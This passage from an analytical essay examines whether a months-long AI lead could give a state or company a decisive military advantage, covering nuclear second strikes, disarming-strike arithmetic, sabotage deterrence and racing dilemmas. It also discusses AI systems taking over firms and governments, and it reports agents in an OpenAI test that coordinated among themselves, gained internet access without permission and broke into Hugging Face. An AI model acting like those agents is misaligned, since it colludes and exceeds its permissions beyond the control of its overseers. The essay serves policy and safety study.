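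Davidson turned out to be imagining a rival with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining one with little or no AI. Davidson then estimated that, if progress accelerated very fast, a leader six months ahead would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers as its rival, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. He accepted that the rival might copy too slowly to keep up, but expected its AI to be almost as good once the leader's progress levelled off. If building factories took many more years, the rival would still have time to catch up.

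Davidson's kind of rival is closer to the present situation, because China's models are months behind, not decades. But if progress accelerated rapidly, the same few months could mean a much larger difference in ability than they do now. Today's measured gaps would then be a poor guide to how long copying takes, because that would depend on how fast AI was improving at the time.

### Better knowledge and better armed forces

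Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a similar argument to war in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months might be sufficient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) groups him with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

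A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration. At that pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the old rate, but a lead of seven months, roughly what the United States has over China, equals only about six years. Progress would have to be 34 to 51 times as fast for seven months to match the 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner also expected China to steal the key American algorithms unless the AI companies greatly improved their security. Such a theft would eliminate the American lead.

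Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq has another weakness. The coalition had designed better weapons than Iraq's, built them in large numbers over many years, and trained its soldiers to use them. Knowing how to make guided bombs and night sights would have been of little use in January 1991 if the coalition had still had the equipment of the 1960s. Aschenbrenner imagines armies moving from horses and rifles to tanks within a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft a couple of years later. For that to happen, factories would have to finish each generation of weapons before the next made it obsolete.

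Kokotajlo's examples also involve fielded forces. He asks readers to imagine all of 1939 Germany, including its factories, aircraft and trained army, moved back to 1910. Even that Germany might have struggled, since it imported much of its oil and the world produced far less oil in 1910. If the Germany of 1910 had instead received only a library of 1939 engineering books, it would have been much less dangerous, at least for several years. A state that has just developed human-level AI is more like the Germany that received the books.

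Better equipment has not always been enough, either. In 2001 the United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and drove them from power within weeks, but twenty years later the Taliban again controlled Afghanistan.

Suppose both sides need three years to put a new generation of weapons into production and another five to re-equip their forces. When the rival's first new weapons arrive, the leader will have re-equipped a fifth of its forces if it has a one-year lead, and less than an eighth if it has a seven-month lead. A small number of very good weapons could still matter a great deal, as stealth aircraft did, but either lead would leave it in a much weaker position than the coalition's in 1991.

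Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve the production problem and suggests that the economy could grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy doubles in just over two and a half years, which is slower than American aircraft production grew in the Second World War. A rival on the same path one year behind would have an economy only 23 per cent smaller than the leader's. A leader months ahead could dominate through production only if it grew much faster than this, or if its rival was not growing in the same way. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage would not require getting close to the limits of science.

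He is more persuasive about weapons that need little manufacturing. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, before the leader had deployed them widely. Chan and colleagues also cite cyberspace as a domain where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But they think defence could keep pace in largely digital fields, because AI would speed up the work of both attackers and defenders. They also expect the spread of AI and other technologies to help preserve existing checks on power.

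*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country with very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have only today's AI, but not rivals that are slightly behind. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, but a small initial lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country to develop it will not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. A country might gain more by using AI throughout its economy than by leading in AI development.

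### Firms, states and coalitions

According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a small group, such as a company, could do the same. The measured gaps support this distinction, since leading American companies are only weeks apart while the United States is months ahead of China.

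A state might also use its lead to outgrow its rivals economically. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if AI makes growth accelerate, so that larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another, they start by growing at 20 and 10 per cent a year, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. After four years the larger one is six times as large as the smaller. The smaller one stays five years behind throughout, but its share of their combined output falls from a third to a seventh. A lead that stays the same length in time can therefore still become overwhelming, as long as growth keeps accelerating in this way.

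The calculation leaves out trade and copying. Because countries left behind could trade with one another, Davidson thinks the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States produces about a quarter. He thinks AI could raise its share to around 70 per cent, based on an analogy with how Britain's share grew during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a coalition could start from a stronger position than any single state.

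The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would be expensive. American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to foreign businesses such as German factories, but those factories would then build the new robots in Germany. A coalition would also risk splitting after it wins. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the winners together.

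Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a coalition of AI projects is hard to form, and that a successful one would be just another project with a decisive advantage. The second point is true by definition, but in practice it matters whether using the advantage requires the agreement of one company or thirty governments.

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, the company acquires physical capital worth $1 trillion and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If it doubles once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it grows to only $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if the company's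 AI had already improved far beyond human level.

The leading AI company would still depend on others. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the second-best company. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it or bribing its employees. He also suggested that a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, but conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times as much computing power.

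### Who builds the AI and who controls it

In response to Christiano's distinction, Kokotajlo argued that a company need not fight a state if it can take one over. In the review, he imagined a company gaining control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps underhand methods. He usually assumed that AI systems the company had built or bought would already have taken control of it. With control of the government, the company would have the state's armed forces, factories and power to tax, so the 10,000-fold objection would no longer apply.

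In the discussion under Grace's post, the conquests by Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro came up as a precedent. Each man conquered an American empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers pointed out that the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage, that European diseases had killed much of the population, and that many local people had joined the invaders. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small group can seize a large state by exploiting its divisions. They are weaker evidence that a lead in technology is enough, because the diseases and the allies may have mattered more than the weapons.

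A takeover of this kind might not require superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that ambitious people could use AI of intermediate ability to gain complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves, since AI would have an easier task with willing help from people who already had power. Chan and colleagues write that people with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and that a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate with an illegal order.

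A state can also take control of a company, which may be more likely than the reverse. Governments can nationalise AI projects or requisition their computers, and Christiano expected them to do so if a firm became dominant. A government could easily seize the company if it understood early what the company had built, but this might be much harder once it relied on the company's AI for advice and defence.

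The builder of an AI may also give up control by selling many organisations versions adapted to their own goals. As Grace points out, the copies would then work for much of society, not just for the builder.

Finally, an AI might follow goals of its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that seeking a decisive advantage through advanced AI could therefore be a fundamental mistake for a state, because the state might not control what it had built. Chan and colleagues describe a recent, small-scale example of AI agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cyber tests to complete separately, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They did this even though OpenAI had built them and was running them on its own systems. A lead of months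 over China would not have given the US government control over them.

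## Could rivals block a decisive advantage before it is used?

Even if a state controlled its AI and used it to build far better weapons than anyone else had, its strongest rivals would still have nuclear weapons. The leader would not have a decisive strategic advantage if a rival could still destroy several of its cities. To gain one, it would have to eliminate the rival's second strike (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack) or reduce the retaliation to a level the leader was willing to bear. Any future leader in AI will face this problem, which the United States did not face before 1949.

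The political scientist James Fearon explains why the test is so hard in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A nuclear missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is still intact. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

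Fearon compares older wars between major powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. AI that made a country richer or its army more effective would help it in the older kind of war, but much less in a conflict between nuclear powers.

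### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended, in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. AI could simulate the attack, but only by relying on assumptions about the enemy that no test could confirm. Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

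Destroying every target is demanding. If the attacker destroys each of n targets with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 50 targets | All of 200 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Better AI would raise the chance of destroying each target, but the leader would also have to know how high that chance was. A government that estimated it at 99.9 per cent for each of 200 targets would expect an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the true figure was 99 per cent per target, the chance of destroying them all would be 13 per cent.

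The defender can make the attacker's task harder without having equally good AI. It can add false targets with cheap decoys. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that enough decoys would make it impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data in time. The defender can also make choices at random. If a general chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because it has no information about the toss. A submarine captain could choose a patrol area in the same way.

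Fearon argues that a state can protect its command system from cyberattack by isolating its most important systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and sending orders using printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the command system only for a while, and the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the system. The attacker would therefore still depend on missiles and sensors, which have a long conversion lag, even though the software itself takes very little time to field.

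The other way to escape retaliation is a near-perfect defence, which Fearon considers even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. A rival that could no longer rely on missiles could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior.

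Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash a country's leaders and officers. His argument is also less convincing for small arsenals. A good but imperfect attacker would have a better than even chance of success against a state with ten launchers (the left-hand column of the table). North Korea has some added protection because its conventional missiles can reach Seoul, but other small nuclear powers may not have an equivalent.

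### Winning battles without disarming the rival

A leading state could use better weapons in smaller wars without targeting its rivals' nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize or hold territory that matters less to its opponent than national survival. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. But he suspects that better sensors and more accurate weapons would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

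The political scientist Alex Weisiger is also doubtful. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that intelligence helps less in war than one might expect because opponents avoid being predictable. Germany famously outwitted its enemies when it conquered France in 1940, but the French and British commanders could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have risked failure.

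Greater speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides used jamming equipment and simple netting against drones. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI-controlled weapons would have to replace them constantly. Weisiger concludes that the rate of resupply would limit what such an army could do.

Even a decisive military victory might not produce the political result the victor wanted. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. AI-written propaganda might strengthen resistance, since people would suspect that any message favouring the occupier came from a machine.

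These arguments are strongest when the two sides have fairly similar military capabilities, as Russia and Ukraine do. Weisiger expects the gap between modern and backward armies to grow. He also predicts that military AI will have blind spots for enemies to exploit, but he is extrapolating from the odd mistakes of current AI, and human-level AI may have fewer blind spots. His point about occupation is harder to rebut, although a leader that only wanted to stop others from building rival weapons would not need to govern those rivals.

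### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike practical even without superintelligence. He imagines a world between 2032 and 2038 in which AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China is significantly ahead. AI would make weapons cheaper and quicker to develop by automating most of the design, software and coordination.

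The attacker would need three things at once. It would have to delay the rival's decision to launch until its own missiles had reached the rival's silos. It would have to find most of the submarines at sea, along with any mobile launchers that had left their bases. Its missile defences would also have to stop whatever survived.

Neither the first strike nor the missile defence has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's weapons and the defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, 0.5 per cent of the original arsenal gets through. For a rival that started with 200 single-warhead missiles, that is one hit on average. Pimpale notes that much would then depend on whether the attacker was willing to lose a city or two.

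The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in known places such as silos, ports and garrisons. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Pimpale thinks the target country's leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the attack and order a response. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make some leaders more willing to consider such a strike.

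A superpower's second strike has looked vulnerable before, even without AI. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. Still, the Soviet Union kept enough weapons to deter an attack.

### The missile-defence figures

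The plan depends on missile defence far better than what exists today. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 44 interceptors could engage eleven warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of them.

Pimpale thinks it highly likely that improved interceptors could defeat 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. At today's success rate, ten shots at each warhead would give about a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. That would take 3,200 shots, which is conceivable if each rocket carries dozens of small interceptors. But this calculation assumes the shots fail independently. A decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the other nine, and the attacker could not test its defences against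 the rival's real decoys before attacking.

The plan also calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, to hit missiles before they release their warheads. Pimpale puts the cost at around $20 billion, half to make them and half to launch them. This assumes that each one-tonne interceptor costs $100,000 and that launch costs fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. The total would be $250 billion to $310 billion if launch costs stayed at today's level and each interceptor cost what the US government estimated in 1988, adjusted for inflation. A superpower could still afford that over several years.

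Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Launching 100,000 tonnes would take 1,000 flights of a rocket carrying 100 tonnes, or one flight every day or two for three to five years. Even that might not be enough, because by Pimpale's rule of thumb, it takes 10,000 orbiting interceptors to stop each missile fired in quick succession from the same place. Stopping 20 missiles from one submarine would therefore take 200,000 interceptors.

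### Which side does the conversion lag favour?

Pimpale estimates that a state could achieve this capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Two years looks optimistic because he allows three to five years to build the missile defences alone. He also acknowledges that mass-producing the interceptors depends largely on tacit manufacturing knowledge, which AI may not be able to replace.

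Pimpale's plan works best as a surprise, but it relies on a defence that is almost impossible to hide. A rival that watched thousands of interceptors go into orbit could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons. That might take days, while the interceptors would take years. The attacker would then face alert, dispersed forces, which Pimpale considers much harder to destroy.

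A rival would also have time to build more weapons with technology it already has. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in mid-2024. The Soviet Union responded to American missile-defence plans in the 1980s by greatly expanding its arsenal.

Pimpale argues that the attacker will always be a step ahead, because its better AI can counter each defense faster than the defender can produce the next one, and because its costs will fall while the defender's do not. The argument depends on the attacker staying far ahead in AI. If its lead remains at about seven months, the defender will spend most of the three to five years of construction with AI at least as good as the attacker had when construction began. The attacker would need its lead to grow rapidly and its factories to keep up with its designs.

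On present evidence, the lag between human-level AI and new military technologies favours a rival that already has a large arsenal, watches the leader closely and can build more weapons. It offers less protection to a state with a small arsenal and little industry. If AI-run industry cut construction times from years to months, even a large nuclear power might not have time to respond.

### Arsenals, alliances and bargaining

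The countermeasures have their own dangers. A state that fears losing its silos may decide to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, and such sensors have given false alarms. Fearon warns that efforts to restore a second-strike capability could be risky as well as expensive, even if they succeed.

Pimpale also considers bombs designed to spread as much fallout as possible, which a desperate state could explode on its own territory. He thinks they might deter an attacker, but most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would harm its own people far more than the enemy. The leading state could also prepare for the threat in advance.

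Allies are a more practical form of protection. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. China could not safely disarm the United States without considering British and French submarines too. Pimpale mentions this problem but largely leaves it out, arguing that similar tactics would work against the smaller powers. To dominate the world, the leader would have to disarm all eight other nuclear-armed states or frighten them into submission, and an attack on one would put the rest on alert.

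The two sides could also make a deal before the leader finished its weapons. Pimpale uses Fearon's argument that war destroys so much that there should usually be some agreement both sides prefer to it. The main difficulty is that the leader may break its promises once it is stronger. It could back those promises by placing weapon designs or AI weights in escrow, to be released to the rival if the leader cheated. AI inspectors might check secret sites and report only whether the state had complied. Both sides would then erase the inspectors' memories.

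Such a deal could still be very unequal. The leader would base its demands on the power it expected to have later, and Pimpale thinks it might ask for access to markets, natural resources or most of the wealth in space. He argues that the follower should accept early, since the terms would only get worse. But a follower that expected the weapons to take fifteen years, or never to work, would see no reason to accept. Disagreement about the length of the lag could therefore prevent the deal as easily as distrust could.

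### Sabotaging the AI

Rivals could also act before any new weapons existed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have them at its mercy. The rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed, and the state would hold back because it expected sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default.

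Rivals could start with espionage, then escalate to secret interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and missile strikes. The final step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Protecting a project against all of these would be extremely difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

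Even if sabotage only delays the leader, the delay could be long enough for a close follower to catch up. Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together might set the leader back by several months, and a follower seven months behind would need a delay of only seven months to draw level. Repeating the sabotage would be harder once the leader had improved its security.

Pimpale also argues that strikes on data centres would probably come too late, because the leader could keep running its existing models with little computing power even if it could no longer train new ones. That is true of a few copies, but a leader that wanted millions of AI researchers to design its weapons would need a great many chips, so losing its data centres would still slow the work. Once the designs were finished, the rival would have to attack factories and launch sites instead.

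A rival also has to know when to act. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, expects outsiders to find it hard to track progress towards human-level AI precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also want each side to make clear what would provoke it. Mueller points out that such red lines generally have a drawback, because an opponent can safely go right up to them.

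Escalation is perhaps the most serious danger. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so the United States might mistake a missile attack on them for an attempt to kill its leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres in remote places and developing better cyberattacks, so that nobody has to use missiles. These measures would reduce the risk, but a government would still not know how its rival would respond to the first missile.

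Mutual Assured AI Malfunction resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, but one whose AI project is sabotaged loses time and money, and might think the risk worth taking. The threat also doesn't deter both sides equally. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sabotage the leader's AI and accept retaliation against its own, since it would lose less than the leader. The idea is more convincing as a description of what a frightened rival might do than as a reason to expect stability.

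China might also prefer to leave American projects alone, because sabotage would damage the research it hoped to obtain. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States develop the AI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use.

### Does racing for the advantage defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands it, it will see a successful American project as a threat to China's survival and have reason to stop it.

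This creates a dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal the AI, the project will help China keep up, and if they can't, China may attack instead. The paper considers three ways out and finds none satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it was likely to win, but the race would then be so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

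Winning the race would bring two further dangers. AI that could overpower the world's armed forces would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and racing would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their own country.

*The Manhattan Trap* uses a simple game to show how states might avoid this outcome. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so the problem is one of trust, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

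The scores determine how much trust they need. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is more than one ninth. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, q would have to be more than one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

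The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think victory would be. A president who expected to win without a war and keep control of the AI would not accept the paper's scores. A president might also race out of fear. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

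The conversion lag makes the dilemma worse for a state seeking domination, because its rivals could still act after it had human-level AI. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind can take reassurance from the lag, since it could lose the race to human-level AI and still have time to protect its second-strike capability.

### When leaders believe the lag is short

Governments will act on what they believe about the lag, which may be wrong. Suppose the leading state needs eight years to build a disarming capability, and its rival needs three to make its nuclear forces secure. If the rival knows this, it can start securing its forces and has no need to attack. If it believes the leading state needs only one year, it may think it has to strike now or surrender later.

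Mueller considers this kind of preventive attack the most likely route from an AI race to war. He argues that the true rate of progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows that a government can start a disastrous war because it finds the alternative intolerable. A state that had already gained human-level AI might also attack to stop others from catching up.

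Such attacks are far from inevitable. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Mueller observes that deterrence usually works, and that leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognise them. He worries more about small or secret attacks, which seem less risky and can escalate. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a state that expects nobody to find out it was responsible.

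Mueller groups the ways of discouraging an attack into protection, threats and reassurance, which can work against one another. For example, hiding a data centre makes it harder to hit but makes rivals more suspicious about what is inside. Spare capacity and better methods of tracing cyberattacks are safer choices because they threaten nobody. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate what its AI will do for its armed forces. That may be difficult for the United States, where companies attract investment by making such claims.

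Even if rivals correctly believed the lag was long, some dangers would remain. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the same collection that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's point also applies to the conversion lag, since rivals could misjudge secret weapons work for years. But a faster race would help only if it were also more open, and competition gives each side reasons for secrecy.

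Mueller recommends talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks, although he expects them to help only a little at first. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a related point, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but neither government can learn from it how soon the other might have a disarming capability.

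Limits on AI itself would be hard to check. In the collection's final chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI look much the same, and that inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. Large weapons are easier to count. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 and used satellites to check compliance. A similar limit on interceptors in orbit would cover the slowest and most visible part of Pimpale's plan. He warns that a state could disguise these weapons as a data centre in space, so inspectors would probably have to examine some satellites before launch.
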